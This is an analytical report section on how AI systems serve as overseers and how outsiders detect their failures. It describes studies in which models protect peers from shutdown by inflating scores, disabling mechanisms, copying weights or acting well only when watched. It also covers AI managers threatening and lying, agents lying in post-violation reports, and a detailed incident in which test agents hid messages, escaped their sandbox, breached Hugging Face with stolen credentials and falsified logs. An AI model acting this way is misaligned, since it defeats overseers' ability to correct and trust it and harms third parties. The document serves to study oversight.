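A model can favour its own writing without any loyalty to the author. It tends to write what it rates highly, so it will probably give its own writing high ratings even when it doesn't know who wrote it. Human examiners also like essays that resemble their own. To find out whether a judge is favouring a colleague, researchers have to test it in cases where its verdict affects something it might protect.

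### Models that protect other models

Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues did this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), with experiments set at a fictional AI company. One model, the critic, has to evaluate another model or manage the files that contain its weights. If the critic does the job properly, the company will shut the other model down. In one version, described in the supplement *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, the company shuts down any agent that scores below a threshold, such as 80, and the other model's real score is below it. Nobody asks the critic to protect the other model. The critic only learns how well the two have worked together.

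All eight models tested protected another model at least some of the time. They inflated scores, switched off the shutdown mechanism, behaved well only when they thought people were watching, or copied the weights to another server. They did this even for models they recognised as uncooperative, but more often for good partners. In the most extreme results that Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted partner in 99.7 percent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a partner's weights in up to 97 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing the task and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

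The setup of such tests can affect their results. Kahn notes that Google DeepMind had traced earlier findings of self-preservation largely to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without that language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also tried the weight-copying scenario in two of the software tools that companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the weights frequently.

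*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed that critics favour other models and favour good partners more, but could not confirm the size of the effect. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash, which had produced the 99.7 percent figure, differed by more than 20 points. When Potter's team re-ran that model with an unchanged set-up, their results also differed from their published ones, perhaps because Google had changed something on its side.

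The replication also replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested this way, critics protected people about as much as they protected AIs, which counts against the idea that models protect other AIs out of solidarity. Potter's team had suggested several explanations, including role-playing, imitation of training data and an overly broad concept of harm learned in safety training. The last fits the human result well, because a model that has learned to avoid hurting anyone might avoid getting a person fired or an AI shut down.

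This leniency is less alarming than a conspiracy, but it is still a problem for an oversight chain because a failing system stays in use if a critic passes it out of kindness. If AIs grade each other at several levels, each level may be lenient to the one below. Developers can partly prevent this by not letting the critic know that a failing grade leads to shutdown. Hiding the critic's history with the other system would not be enough, since critics also protected partners they had reason to distrust.

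Models can also treat each other harshly. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) tested what an AI manager does when a subordinate model refuses a task. Anthropic's models neither threatened the subordinate nor falsely claimed success. All the models from other developers threatened the subordinate, and Grok and Gemini also lied that the subordinate had finished the work. A harsh manager that lies about the outcome is no more useful to the people above it than a lenient one.

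### Models that report wrongdoing

Some models break ranks without anyone asking them to. Anthropic evaluated 14 leading models with *Petri* (2025), a tool that uses AI agents to test other models in many simulated situations. In one set of tests, a model worked as an agent inside a fictional organisation and received a routine job, such as summarising documents for a meeting. The documents contained evidence of wrongdoing, buried among other material, and models sometimes reported it.

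Whether the models reported wrongdoing depended heavily on how much freedom their instructions gave them and on whether the organisation's leaders were involved. Some also tried to report things that the scenario described as harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that these models may have been following a familiar story about whistleblowers more than a consistent wish to prevent harm. If so, they would be poor overseers, because they would raise false alarms about innocent situations that resembled the story and might stay silent about harm that didn't.

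A direct order from a chief executive can lead AI agents to conceal crimes. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive tells an AI agent to delete messages that point to fraud and to violence against an employee who had threatened to report the fraud. Some agents refused, and one called for reporting the matter to the authorities. Others wrote in their reasoning that the messages were evidence of crimes, then chose to protect the firm by deleting them. These agents had no job to lose, unlike a human assistant, who might do the same for fear of being fired.

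An overseer may also need to speak up about its peers. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put AI agents in teams on programming tasks where a test contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass by cheating. In 140 teams, one extra agent told the others that it was cheating. Of the 420 agents in these teams, 332 read its message, but agents in only nine teams posted anything. Agents that expressed disapproval did so in their final reports to the user, which may be more useful because the user can act on it. In 60 further teams that mixed different models, the cheating rate was 60 percent when the extra agent was silent, 65 percent when it was honest and 72 percent when it cheated. The honest agent therefore didn't reduce cheating, though the differences are too small to support a firm conclusion.

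Training can change how often models report problems to humans. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained groups of agents by rewarding their collective results and tested them repeatedly during training. The agents refused to take control from humans and would not approve unsafe products. One warned the others that a product would put a known fire risk into customers' homes. But in two of three scenarios that tested oversight, the agents became less likely to report the problem to a human. In the whistleblowing scenario, reporting fell until around step 170 of training, then returned to its step-50 level by step 190. One hypothesis for the decline is that training rewarded the agents for what happened inside the group and gave them no reason to contact anyone outside it.

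Similarly, the diplomats' behaviour shifted towards what their surroundings rewarded. A developer could respond by rewarding reports to outsiders during training, as *Avalon-M1* suggests. But a model might then learn to report too much, like the models that objected to sugar in candy, and human reviewers would have to sort through the false alarms.

### An auditor that changes its mind

An overseer can also come to side with the overseen just by listening to it. The writer Rohit Krishnan tested this with AI auditors in a blog post, *Who Audits the Auditors?*. He ran 150 cases about procurement, requests for special access and the disclosure of a model's weaknesses. In each case, an AI actor had some evidence for a decision, but not enough to meet the policy. An AI auditor gave a first verdict, and in most versions the actor could then reply before the auditor gave a final one.

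Krishnan counted a failure when the auditor correctly objected to a decision but ultimately found it compliant, sometimes with caveats, even though the actor had supplied no new evidence that the rules allowed. This happened in 12 percent of cases. When he reminded the auditor to stay independent and rely on evidence, the rate fell to 4 percent. In the 25 cases where the actor could not reply, the auditor never wrongly found the decision compliant.

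These auditors saw the problem but stopped treating it as one when the actor described it differently, so better detection would not have helped them. The failures that remained after the reminder were all about disclosing a model's weaknesses, and reasonable people can disagree about how much disclosure is enough. These failures occurred especially when the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning and respond to the exact point the auditor doubted.

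This is a small experiment by one author, who built the cases to be borderline, so the rates are weak evidence of how often auditors would fail in practice. The comparison between cases with and without a reply is more informative. If the true failure rate without a reply were also 12 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in 25 cases would be 0.88²⁵, or about 4 percent.

Krishnan considers a rule under which an auditor may drop an objection only after receiving evidence that answers it, or after openly withdrawing the requirement and explaining why. He also recognizes that this rule would make the auditor more rigid than a sensible person, since people often change their minds for good reasons when someone interprets the same facts in a new way. A developer could instead keep both verdicts and send any reversal made without new evidence to a second auditor that hasn't read the actor's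 reply. The second auditor would help only if it didn't share the first one's weaknesses.

### When overseers make the same mistakes

Suppose that three overseers each miss 20 percent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a fault in 0.2³ = 0.8 percent of cases. Now suppose that 10 percent of cases fall in a blind spot common to all three. Each still misses 20 percent overall, so on the remaining cases each misses about 11 percent. If m is each overseer's miss rate, b the share of cases in the common blind spot and k the number of overseers, the share that everyone misses is

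b + (1 − b) × [(m − b)/(1 − b)]ᵏ.

With m = 0.2, b = 0.1 and k = 3, this comes to about 10.1 percent, nearly 13 times the figure for independent overseers.

Even a bad overseer can help a great deal if it is different from the others. Two of the overseers with the common blind spot together miss 11.1 percent of faults. If a third overseer misses 40 percent of faults, independently of the other two, the three together miss 0.111 × 0.4, or about 4.4 percent. That is a lower miss rate than the panel would have with a third good overseer who shared the blind spot.

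How similar are the mistakes of real models? Goel, Strüber and colleagues studied this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They could not simply count how often two models agree, because any two accurate models will agree most of the time. If two models are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent. Their measure therefore compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

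similarity = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected).

If the two models agree on 91 percent of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are in each answer.

Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This extends self-preference to similar models. It connects the two ways an AI overseer can fail, favouritism and shared error, because a judge that makes the same error as the system it is judging will mark the wrong answer as correct and so appear to favour that system. The study also found that a strong model learns more from a weaker supervisor when their knowledge differs. The most worrying finding for oversight chains is that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

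Kim, Garg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options on a four-option question would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither.

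Overseers do more harm when they agree on a wrong answer than when they are wrong in different ways, because people tend to treat agreement as confirmation. The model that Wen and colleagues tested did the same. Models can also share biases. *Self- and Other-Labels* reviews earlier work in which the order, length or emotional tone of answers swayed model judges. If every model on a panel prefers longer answers, the panel may agree on a long answer that is wrong.

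These results come mostly from questions with known answers and from models that are now more than a year old. They don't show how often two current models would miss the same hidden flaw in a large program. Their mistakes might be less similar on that task, because there are many ways to search a program, or more similar, because most models have seen little training data on well-hidden flaws. A developer could find out by planting faults and recording how often all the overseers miss the same one. Separate scores for each overseer can hide a weak panel, because overseers that score well individually may still miss the same faults.

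Human overseers can also share blind spots, for example because many of the PCAOB's staff came from the big audit firms. But two inspectors with the same training still have different careers and memories, while two copies of a model start out identical. A few companies supply most of the leading models, which limits the variety available to a developer.

### Could trained honesty be steadier than human virtue?

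A defender of AI overseers can argue that some of this evidence supports using them, because it shows that human honesty is unreliable. Laboratory participants took about a quarter of the possible gain from lying, and diplomats behaved worse the longer they stayed. An AI overseer's weights don't change between cases unless somebody retrains it. It doesn't get tired or fall out with its employer, and nobody can offer it a better-paid job. If developers could train a model to be honest once, they could use it on every case.

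Fixed weights do prevent one kind of drift, but a model with fixed weights can still behave differently when its input changes. Krishnan's auditors changed their verdicts within a single case, and how much the models in Anthropic's tests reported depended on their instructions. Developers also retrain their models often, and the agents in *Avalon-M1* changed how they reported over fewer than 200 training steps. If the trained honesty has a flaw, every copy of the model has it, whereas a human inspectorate with a few dishonest members still has its honest ones.

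So the strength of the reply depends on whether anyone can verify the honesty. Rerunning a review with only the name of the model under review changed can reveal favouritism. The peer-preservation studies suggest also varying whether the overseer knows that a low score will lead to a shutdown. The sugar-in-candy scenarios instead keep the appearance of wrongdoing and remove the harm.

Testers also have to look for more than one kind of dishonesty. The replication of the peer-preservation study tested a small model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of training. The combined rate of the four kinds of misbehaviour hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1. But the model became less likely to copy another model's weights (the rate fell from 9.1 to 2.8) and more likely to behave well only when it thought people were watching (0.7 to 5.0). Testing only for copied weights would have suggested that training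 had solved most of the problem. The result comes from one small model, so larger models may behave differently.

A perfect test record only puts an upper limit on an overseer's failure rate. By a standard rule of thumb, if an overseer passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. To show with that confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. An overseer failing at that rate would still fail about 100 times in a million verdicts. The calculation holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real cases.

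Asking an AI overseer whether it was honest is little use. *The Agent Knew* (2026) studied agents built on four openly available models that broke rules and then had to report what they had done. Across 1,081 violations in which the agent knew the relevant facts, agents that had asked for permission after the act lied in 70 percent of their reports, compared with 8 percent for the others. Showing the agent an accurate record of events just before it wrote its report reduced this kind of lie only from 80 to 71 percent, so forgetfulness doesn't explain the lying.

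*The Agent Knew* also found that the models' internal states could forecast unauthorised actions. Human employers have no such evidence about their staff. If the finding holds for larger models, a developer could check what an overseer knew when it approved something, instead of relying on what it wrote. But the method requires access to the model's weights, which for most leading models only the developer has. Outsiders would have to trust the developer's reading of its own overseer. The forecasts could also fail in a new model, and people would need some other evidence of dishonesty to notice the failure.

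Models trained to be honest may currently be more consistently honest than people in situations similar to those they were tested in. Nobody has shown that this holds in other situations, and the studies from 2025 and 2026 include several cases where a small change in the situation changed what models did.

### What a human reviewer inherits

An amplified overseer has her own motives, but she can only act on what she finds out, so the more she relies on the AI, the more its mistakes affect her oversight.

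Suppose that the AI misses 20 percent of faults and that she would miss 40 percent working alone. If she examines every case herself as well, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's, the two together miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 percent. If she looks only at the cases the AI flags, she inherits all of its omissions and misses at least 20 percent, plus any real faults that she wrongly dismisses. If she also examines a random tenth of the cases it didn't flag, and dismisses no real faults, the share falls to

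0.2 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.6) = 18.8 percent.

A small spot check therefore catches few extra faults. It is still worth doing because it lets her estimate how many faults the AI is missing, which she could not do from the flagged cases alone.

She may inherit errors even when she examines everything. An AI summary can leave out the detail that would have worried her, and a confident explanation can make a weak case look settled. Wen and colleagues showed that people can correct a model that outperforms them at a task, so she doesn't inherit every error. But people and models may find the same cases hard, which would make the 8 percent figure too optimistic.

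She can reduce the problem by recording her own view before she reads the AI's, so that its mistakes can't shape that first view, though this takes time that her employer may not want to pay for. She should also see how the AI reached its conclusion. In Krishnan's experiment, the auditor first objected to a decision, then called it compliant with some caveats, without having seen any new evidence. A reviewer who received only the final verdict would not have known about the initial objection.

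## Outside detectors: who finds the failures that the chain misses

When a human reviewer and her AI assistant both miss a failure, it may come to light only if somebody outside the oversight chain notices it.

### Patrols and alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that the US Congress seemed to neglect its duty to oversee government agencies because scholars had been looking for the wrong kind of oversight. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, to find violations and deter others. In "fire-alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the information and legal rights to challenge an agency's decisions, and responds when they complain.

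McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators would sensibly prefer alarms. A patrol spends much of its time on conduct that bothers nobody, and it can still miss serious violations because it only checks a sample. With alarms, the people affected do most of the searching, and legislators get credit for helping them.

An AI monitor is a patrol that may not need to sample, because it can read every action an agent takes. But it still misses whatever it doesn't recognise as wrong, and it may lack information that the people who raise alarms have, because they know that something has harmed them. Alarms also miss some problems. In Olken's study, village meetings reduced missing wages but not missing materials.

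### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales measured how much outsiders contribute to uncovering fraud. They identified who had revealed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Media | 13% |
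| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |

Others, including share analysts and short sellers, found the rest. Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to check company accounts, together found about one fraud in six. Employees found about as many as those two combined, but in 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities.

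Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government collect part of the money it recovers, which matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries.

These shares cover only the frauds that somebody found. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, the same economists later estimated how many go undetected. They used the collapse in 2002 of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, after which new auditors and many others looked hard at Andersen's former clients. Suppose that a share f of companies commit fraud, that d is the usual chance of exposure and that D is the higher chance under this scrutiny. The exposed share is then f × d among ordinary companies and f × D among Andersen's former clients, and dividing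 one by the other gives

(f × d)/(f × D) = d/D.

The ratio was about a third. Since D can't exceed 1, the usual chance of exposure is at most a third, and lower if some of the former clients' frauds stayed hidden. This assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. The economists estimated that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year.

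### Wirecard

The case of the German payments company Wirecard shows what outsiders can do when official overseers fail, and how long it can take. The journalist Dan McCrum began questioning its accounts in the *Financial Times* in 2015, and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, published accusations in 2016. Its auditor, EY, kept approving the accounts, and in 2018 Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies.

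Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, gave the *Financial Times* internal documents, which the newspaper used in early 2019 to report on suspected forgery. The German financial regulator, BaFin, responded by banning short sales of Wirecard shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. More documents, published that October, pressured the company into hiring KPMG for a special audit. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify much of the profit Wirecard had claimed. In June EY refused to sign the latest accounts because €1.9 billion in cash could not be found, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days. The *Financial Times* reported that for more than three years EY had not directly asked a Singapore bank about money the bank supposedly held for Wirecard.

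The outsiders needed several different things to succeed. Gill had seen the forgeries from inside the company, and McCrum and the short sellers could read accounts well enough to doubt them. The newspaper had lawyers and could keep publishing while prosecutors investigated its staff. But for five years, they lacked anyone with authority who would act.

### What an outsider would need to catch an AI chain

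An alarm works only if an outsider can see the effects of a failure, understand them, report them safely and find someone who will act. Let s, u, r and a be the chances of these steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded. The chance that one outsider's alarm leads to a correction is

s × u × r × a.

If each probability is 0.7, the alarm works 24 percent of the time. Five independent outsiders would raise that to about 75 percent. Wirecard's critics were not independent, because they all relied on the same regulator to listen.

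Chains of AI overseers make the effects of failures harder to see. A customer who buys AI-written software notices when it crashes. But developers also use AI internally to train, test and monitor other AI, and when an internal monitor wrongly clears a dangerous action, there may be no customer to complain. Outsiders see the harm only if it spreads beyond the company, perhaps long after the mistake.

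Outsiders who do notice a failure may not understand it. An AI agent can take thousands of steps overnight and write notes in abbreviations meant for other agents. Few victims of an AI failure could reconstruct how it happened.

How protected outsiders are when they report a failure depends on who they are. A company that an AI has attacked can speak freely, but an employee can lose her job and an evaluator can lose access to the next model. The developer is usually the one who acts on the report. Public authorities tend to get involved later, once the failure is known.

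### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can break into software through a particular flaw. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Some had tasks that could not be solved as intended and looked for ways to cheat.

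According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents all had access to an internal server that supplied software packages, and they used it as a message board by putting notes in folder names. They also found a previously unknown flaw in the server that let them reach the internet. There they collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July, they used those credentials to get into Hugging Face's own systems, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

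Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts had linked several signals to a single intrusion. The company could tell that AI agents were behind the attack but not which model powered them. It used other AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried leading commercial models for this, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), on its own computers.

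OpenAI did not know that it was responsible for the attack when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a worried customer, to ask whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its systems, which at first seemed unrelated. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced, and said that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI went public on 21 July, roughly ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

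OpenAI had seen several warnings before the attack. In May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents using the package server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the server, responders found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July. It says that its incident response leaders did not yet grasp the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

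So the overseers inside OpenAI could see the problem before the outsiders could, but the last step, getting someone to act, failed. Hugging Face treated the same kind of behaviour as an emergency because it was the victim. OpenAI also says the automated review system it uses in its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions, but that system was not running in these tests. The claim is plausible, though OpenAI checked it only afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

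The alarm was also partly due to luck. Hugging Face has security specialists and enough computing power to run a large model, and a smaller victim might have noticed nothing. The agents then broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, where, Axios reports, they could read 956 stored secrets. No outsider was in a position to notice that break-in, and OpenAI's own monitoring detected it.

Like Andersen's collapse, the attack prompted a search that turned up older misconduct. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and found that cheating had increased during the training of the models involved. In one case, training had rewarded an agent for copying the answer it was supposed to work out.

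### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

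The agents were trying to fool the program that scored their test. They quickly worked out how to produce the code that proves a successful break-in, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check their records for how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. One agent coordinated much of the effort by handing out hundreds of assignments. Some agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own task but gave the others information.

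Agents also researched how to falsify their own records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent made it look as though it had run a different command from the one it ran. All the cases the investigators found were small trials and easy to spot. But an outsider who works from a developer's logs could still be misled, because the investigators could not rule out tampering that left no trace.

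The investigation improved because the outside investigators could ask for more. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators checked the new set by picking 100 messages at random and checking whether it included the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity.

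But OpenAI chose the questions, and it excluded the warnings in May, the break-in at OpenAI itself, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. The outsiders could therefore explain what the agents did but not why OpenAI's overseers had let them continue, which is where meta-oversight would start. METR has since called for independent investigations to look for root causes as well, such as whether particular training led to misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

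Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledged that this affected judgement calls as they negotiated edits and redactions with OpenAI, but they stood by their conclusions.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Even before the attack, some outsiders had been able to look inside AI companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. METR judged that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small operations without permission. This was a good general warning, but METR could not say where or when such an operation might start.

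Many evaluations give outsiders far less. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but was given only four. A voluntary standard for evaluators states that 20 are often necessary. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post.

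In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic began with staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its products to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release had mentioned this conflict of interest.

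OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for Apollo are the clearest, and the blogger thezvi quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. They will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred inside the company, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

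Critics think this falls well short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can talk to and that Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but other critics make similar points. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, carried by Boise State Public Radio). She thinks conversations with employees are important because outsiders can learn from them what they are missing.

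OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods are meant to address moves like Brian Sweet's from the PCAOB to KPMG.

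The critics' point about employees is the most serious one for detection. Approved interviews help an assessor answer questions she already has. But one team at OpenAI knew about the May warnings while the people who needed them did not, and an assessor would have had to know about that team to ask to interview it. An employee who approaches an Apollo assessor without approval can't have a substantive conversation until Apollo has told OpenAI. That will discourage the employees who have something awkward to report.

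Evaluators also need to keep their test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train the model to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to staff at Google DeepMind, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This protects the test but doesn't help evaluators find out what happens elsewhere in the company.

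### Who pays, and who can insist

In Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully after a reform that, among other changes, stopped plants from choosing and paying them. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, makes a related argument about AI after comparing audits in nine settings, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and finance. Auditors chosen by the company they audit have a reason to be lenient, because they want to be chosen again. The paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, which could require hundreds of staff in a large jurisdiction. Its case studies describe who does the auditing in each industry but don't measure how well it works.

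AI evaluators are mostly small nonprofits. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, although donors had recently promised it about $71 million when CNBC (2026) reported on the field. It takes no payment from the companies it assesses. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly but says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists also favours a pooled fund. She compares the present arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

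A pool would remove only part of the pressure, because evaluators also depend on companies for access. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation, and even with its own money it could not have done the work without OpenAI's permission. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, has heard evaluators say "we want them to let us back in". Evaluators would have less reason to fear losing access if they had a legal right to return.

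California has taken some steps in that direction. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and another creating a public registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend whether the most powerful AI developers should have to accept embedded evaluators. The registry could help expose conflicts of interest, but neither law gives evaluators a general right to enter a company. Illinois has gone further on audits. MINT Research reports that from 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. Because developers will still commission the audits themselves, the arrangement looks more like Gujarat's before the experiment than after it.

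Compulsory audits have a drawback too. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only to satisfy the law. Evaluators may then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Compulsory audits still seem better than letting a company refuse the evaluator altogether, but this drawback is a reason to keep voluntary investigations like METR's alongside them.

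### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to Korbak, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He said talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property.

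OpenAI disputes this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it gave no more specific reason.

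The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good grounds for dismissing people who mishandle secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to publish those grounds. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend on the true reason. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their phones. If that is accurate, the dismissals weaken the group that exposed more corporate frauds than any other in the table above, just as OpenAI's assessors begin work that relies on conversations with employees. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an assessor would protect both the company's secrets and the staff.

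### When the outsiders use AI as well

Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had far more material than three people could read in six days. Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own model and one of the two used in the attack. About 5 percent of the attacking agents ran on it.

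These analysts made mistakes that people would mostly have avoided. One missed a large part of the data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked by the investigators to review the case, suggested that the first might have been too severe, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

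The investigators saw no sign that their analysts were lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. They read what they could themselves, but spot checks catch common errors more reliably than rare ones. If the analysts misdescribe 5 percent of 1,300 transcripts, a person who carefully reads 30 at random has a 79 percent chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of finding at least one error. If the analysts miss a crucial event that appears in only one transcript, the chance that she reads that transcript is 30/1,300, or about 2 percent.

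Outsiders who rely on AI in this way remain independent in some respects. METR chose what to ask its analysts, rejected some of their work and published their failings. It was much less independent in what it saw. It even needed OpenAI's help to use the model, because the safety filters on GPT-5.6 Sol at first got in the way and OpenAI had to switch them off. An evaluator who criticised the company too sharply could lose both her access and her assistant.

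A model from another developer would be safer in one way, because it would have less reason to excuse failures by the models it checks. Hugging Face had to use such a model, GLM-5.2, and ran it on its own computers, so nobody could withdraw it. But models from different developers can still make the same errors. Evaluators could test for this by planting incidents and checking whether the models miss the same ones, but that takes time, and SecureBio had four days.

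## Scandal and reform: learning from failures that become public

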